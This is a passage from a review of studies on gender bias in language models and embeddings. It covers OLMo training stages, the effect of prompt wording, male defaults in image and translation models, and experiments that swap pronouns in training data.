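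Thaler and colleagues also measured how far each occupation was from an even split, whichever gender was in the majority. The average distance was 25 percentage points in Dolma, 35 for the base model, 21 for SFT and 25 for Instruct. OLMo 7B Instruct and the corpus therefore score the same on this measure, even though the direction has reversed and the model's imbalance mostly favours women.

Neither fine-tuning dataset mentions women more often than men. In the example answers, 61% of the gendered words near occupations are male. Thaler and colleagues suggest that these examples still helped because they are more balanced than Dolma. In the paired answers, the average surplus of male words was 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Training on such pairs moves a model towards the preferred answers and away from the rejected ones, so it can learn to write about women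 more often even though both sets favour men.

Differences in the wording of the prompts may also have contributed. The base model can't reliably follow instructions, so it received unfinished sentences, while the fine-tuned models received requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber".

### OLMo 3 and its fine-tuning data

Gadhia and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, a newer model from the same institute, write short life stories about workers whose gender they did not specify. For nearly all of 84 occupations, however, even the base model made the worker a woman more often than US labour statistics for 2025 would suggest.

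For 15 of these occupations, the researchers followed the model through three later stages of training. They collected 9,600 stories and used another language model to classify each main character as a man or a woman. This classifier was correct on 90.5% of stories where the researchers had specified the gender.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Odds of a female character, relative to the base model | 95% confidence interval |
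|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | example answers | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| Preference training | pairs of better and worse answers | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| Reinforcement learning | problems with checkable answers | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 |

The odds are the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man. If the base model chose a woman in 20% of its stories about some occupation, the odds would be 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 3.14 gives 0.785, or a probability of 44%. Only the rise above the base model is clear, because the intervals for the later stages overlap so much, though Gadhia and colleagues describe a steady rise from stage to stage.

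Occupation affected a character's gender far more than the stage of training did. Other things being equal, the odds that a character was female were over a thousand times higher for a secretary than for a carpenter. The later stages made women considerably more common overall, but the stereotypes persisted, and carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women.

The fine-tuning examples don't obviously explain this. They contain 7.7% more female than male words, but most of the 15 occupations appear in them mainly with men. If the model had copied these associations, its engineers should have become more male. Copying the overall surplus of female words should have made them slightly more female, but Gadhia and colleagues consider that surplus too small to more than double the odds.

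The surplus might look larger compared with the pretraining text, but the study did not count gendered words there. If male pronouns were 1.8 times as common as female ones in that text, which is the ratio among documents in Common Crawl, the fine-tuning examples would be almost twice as favourable to women. But the base model already favoured women, so it can't simply have copied the ratio of pronouns in its training text.

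The occupation figures are also less informative than they look, because the researchers labelled the gender of workers mentioned in users' requests, while fine-tuning usually teaches a model to imitate the answers.

Another 9,600 stories are relevant to Bailey and Leshin's idea that people think of men as varied and women as alike. The requests for these stories specified a man or a woman, and Gadhia and colleagues measured how much the stories about each kind of worker differed from each other in content. In the base model, stories about women were slightly more varied, by 0.23 standard deviations. After supervised fine-tuning, stories about men were more varied, by about 0.5 standard deviations, and the gap was similar after the later training stages.

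This resembles the asymmetry Bailey and Leshin describe, but they expect it when nothing draws attention to gender. When the model chose the gender itself, men's stories were no more varied than women's.

### Prompts that mention gender

Gadhia and colleagues asked the model to fill in missing details, such as "name, gender, ethnicity". Mentioning gender may have changed the answers. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, gave six open models descriptions such as "There is a person with long hair" and measured how likely each model was to continue with "he", "she" or "they". Some versions of the prompt mentioned gender, and some included an instruction or question like those used in a test.

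To compare two versions, they added up the changes in the three probabilities, ignoring the signs, and divided by two:

difference = ½ × (|change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"|)

If "he" fell from 0.7 to 0.3, "they" rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and "she" stayed at 0.2, the difference would be 0.4, out of a maximum of 1. Most models averaged about 0.5, so changing the wording moved around half of the total probability from one pronoun to another. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than adding an instruction, although it had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

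Prompts that looked more like a gender test consistently made "he" less likely and "they" more likely, while the effect on "she" varied between models. Only 1.5% of the continuations with a singular "they" went on to specify a gender, so "they" rarely just postponed the choice.

Some of the prompts ask different questions, since one version asks for the word that comes to mind and another for the "gendered pronoun". But when Gao and Kreiss made the prompts in two published bias tests mention gender more openly, the scores shifted again, and the bias sometimes changed direction. This could be because text about gender bias differs from other text, and the models imitate whichever kind the prompt resembles. That explanation is simpler than supposing that the models can detect a test, which the researchers do not claim.

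This effect could explain why the two OLMo studies disagree about base models. Thaler and colleagues used openings that never mention gender, and their model wrote mostly about men, while Gadhia and colleagues mentioned gender in their request, and their model chose women unusually often. But the two models were also trained on different text, and Gao and Kreiss tested only fine-tuned models. The effect might also account for part of the rise across the stages of OLMo 3, if later training made the model more sensitive to the word "gender".

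Asking a language model directly about gender can miss a male lean that appears in its stories. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compared eight models' answers to direct questions with the stories they wrote in local languages. The study covered 22 tasks, including cooking, playing with children and making large household purchases. The stories were more male than the direct answers in 117 of the 176 combinations of model and task, and the median shift across all 176 was 0.71 points toward male on the rating scale. In most of the combinations where the stories were more female, the direct answers were already so male that the stories could hardly be more so.

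The largest shifts were for cooking and playing with children. When asked directly, Llama 3.1 8B associated cooking almost entirely with women, but the cooks in its stories were clearly male.

### When the default overrides the stereotype

The example of the cooks helps distinguish a masculine default from a stereotype. A model that followed its own stereotype would write about a female cook, but a model with a masculine default may make the cook male simply because nobody specified a gender.

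Models that process images give a stronger example. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested four models on pictures of workers whose gender was unclear. When asked to describe the pictures, three models almost always wrote "the person". When the models had to classify the worker as male or female, they labelled hairdressers male 88% to 97% of the time, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. For babysitters, 93% of whom are women, the figure was 72% to 97%. Two models also labelled most preschool teachers male.

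No model made the opposite error of labelling most workers in a mainly male occupation as female. Stereotypes alone would not produce this pattern. But these models learned from images as well as text, and Guilbeault and Desikan found that 67% of the faces in their Google Images collection were male, so the default need not come from text.

Translation also often requires choosing a gender, because many languages have separate masculine and feminine words for "doctor" or "teacher". *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) reports that when sentences gave no clue to the person's gender, Llama 2 and a translation model called TowerBase used the masculine about 85% of the time. On the same kind of sentence, TowerInstruct, which has had further training on instructions, used it 75% of the time.

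A human translator might also use the masculine as a generic form, but that does not justify errors in sentences that indicate the person's gender. In those sentences, Llama 2 got the gender right for 81% of the men but only 23% of the women. TowerInstruct was more even, at 73% and 52%.

*Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026) tested how a language model fills in sentences from two collections of novels when the word "man" or "woman" is hidden. The model sometimes predicted "person", which tended to replace "man" in phrases that count or rank people, such as "the first person who", and "woman" in phrases that sort people into kinds, such as "the type of person who". "Man" could therefore stand for anyone in a series, while "woman" was more often an example of a type. This fits Bailey and colleagues' finding that "person" lies closer to words for men, though the study used novels rather than web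 text.

### The same text, trained in two ways

None of these comparisons holds the training text constant, which is also the problem with comparing GloVe and fastText. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, solved it by training pairs of models, called Ettin, on the same data. About 70% of the text in the main phase of training came from web crawls. The models range from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, and each pair consists of:

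- a decoder, which learns to predict the next word from the words before it, as chatbots do
- an encoder, which learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides.

The researchers tested encoder and decoder models on sentences about workers, half with a stereotypically male pronoun and half with a stereotypically female one. Both kinds of model chose male pronouns more often than female ones, but encoders chose neutral pronouns much more often than decoders did. Use of female pronouns rose with model size, steadily in decoders but irregularly in encoders.

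Models trained on the same text can therefore favor different pronouns, depending on their training task. The test method may also have contributed, since the researchers had the encoders fill in a blank but compared the probabilities that the decoders assigned to complete sentences. Both kinds of model leaned male, which makes the shared text a likely source, but the strength of the lean in one model does not directly measure the bias in the text.

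### Changing pronouns in the training text

To show that the text causes the bias, researchers have to change the text and train again. An early experiment of this kind used Pythia, a family of models whose developers published the training data, its exact order and 154 saved versions of each model. The developers returned to a version saved near the end of training and repeated the rest with every masculine pronoun replaced by a feminine one (*Pythia*, 2023). They did this for the last 7% of training, or 21 billion tokens, with four sizes of model. For one size, they also tried it on the last 21%.

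The developers then tested the models on WinoBias, in which a model must match pronouns with occupations. Every altered model gave fewer stereotyped answers than before, and the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. A second test, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotyped and less stereotyped sentences, also showed less bias. The models became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

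The developers describe this as isolating the effect of pronoun frequency, but the replacement also gave "she" all the contexts of "he". Representation and stereotypes therefore changed together, as they do when researchers add a gender-swapped copy of a corpus. The altered text also contained no masculine pronouns, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of balanced text.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) developed a more selective procedure in *Rewriting History*. They choose test questions on which a model shows the behaviour they are studying, search the training data for documents that might be responsible, alter those documents and repeat that part of the training. For gender bias, they swapped pronouns only in documents that mention the occupations in the test. This method comes closer to testing associations alone, because most of the corpus keeps its original pronouns.

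Their results support a link between the pronouns that appear with an occupation and the model's bias, but also show that these pronouns are not the only cause. Searching for documents that contain particular words missed some of what mattered. That may be one reason Esiobu and colleagues found no clear link between how often a corpus mentions different groups and how biased models are towards them.

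### Gender in newer embeddings

Chuthamsatid and colleagues found that most of the common words lean male in four newer embedding models but female in OpenAI's. Their results for race, which they measured with the same method, suggest one reason why the models differ. In the BGE model, 99% of the thousand most common words were closer to a list of words for White people than to a list for Black people. The White list includes "American", "British" and "European", while the Black list includes "Congolese", "Haitian" and "Ethiopian", so the result may partly reflect how common the words on each list are. When they compared the White list with one for Asian people, 93% of words leaned White in Microsoft's model and 83% leaned Asian in Google's.

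A small, constant difference between two lists can put most words on the same side of zero, and its direction can differ between models. It would affect common and rare words about equally. This is consistent with the gender results for the models from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, where the male share hardly changes with word frequency.

Comparing words within a model avoids this problem, because a constant difference shifts every word equally. Guilbeault and Desikan did this for about 103,000 words and phrases that people had rated on a scale from abstract to concrete. In all twelve of their models, more abstract terms tended to have a stronger male association, with an average correlation of −0.174 between concreteness and male association. The correlation was stronger for phrases (−0.252) than for single words (−0.085), and in one model it reversed slightly for single words.

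These relationships are weak. Concreteness accounts for about 3% of the variation in gender scores overall and less than 1% for single words. The difference is clearer at the extremes, where the most female tenth of terms averaged 3.42 on the five-point concreteness scale, compared with 2.83 for the most male tenth.

Word frequency does not explain the result for single words. The coefficient was −0.091 with frequency held constant, and −0.099 after the researchers also adjusted for word length, number of meanings, the age at which people learn the word and several other properties. The pattern also appeared within each of five frequency bands. For phrases, similar adjustments removed about half of the association.

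This answers an objection that the 2022 study left open, but for a different claim. An embedding could place most words on the female side and still place abstract words closer to men than concrete words are.

Guilbeault and Desikan looked for the same pattern in model output. They used an existing dataset in which people and three language models gave their first three word associations for each of about 10,500 cue words. The table shows the correlation between a cue's concreteness and the male association of the responses, averaged over the twelve embeddings used to score the responses.

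| Source of the responses | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 | −0.22 |
| People | −0.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.18 |
| Mistral | −0.14 |

The models resemble people here, and only Llama 3 shows a stronger pattern. This result may partly repeat the first one, because an abstract cue such as "justice" tends to bring up other abstract words, and abstract words already score as more male in the embeddings.

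Teleki and colleagues examined an OpenAI embedding for masculine defaults, which Cheryan and Markus define as the treatment of masculine behaviour as normal. They extracted words typical of men's and women's speech from 15,117 podcast episodes, and found masculine defaults in podcasts about business, technology and politics, and video games. The masculine words had more stable representations in the embedding than the feminine ones. The researchers argue that software built on the embedding may therefore work better for men, even if a model wrote "she" as often as "he".
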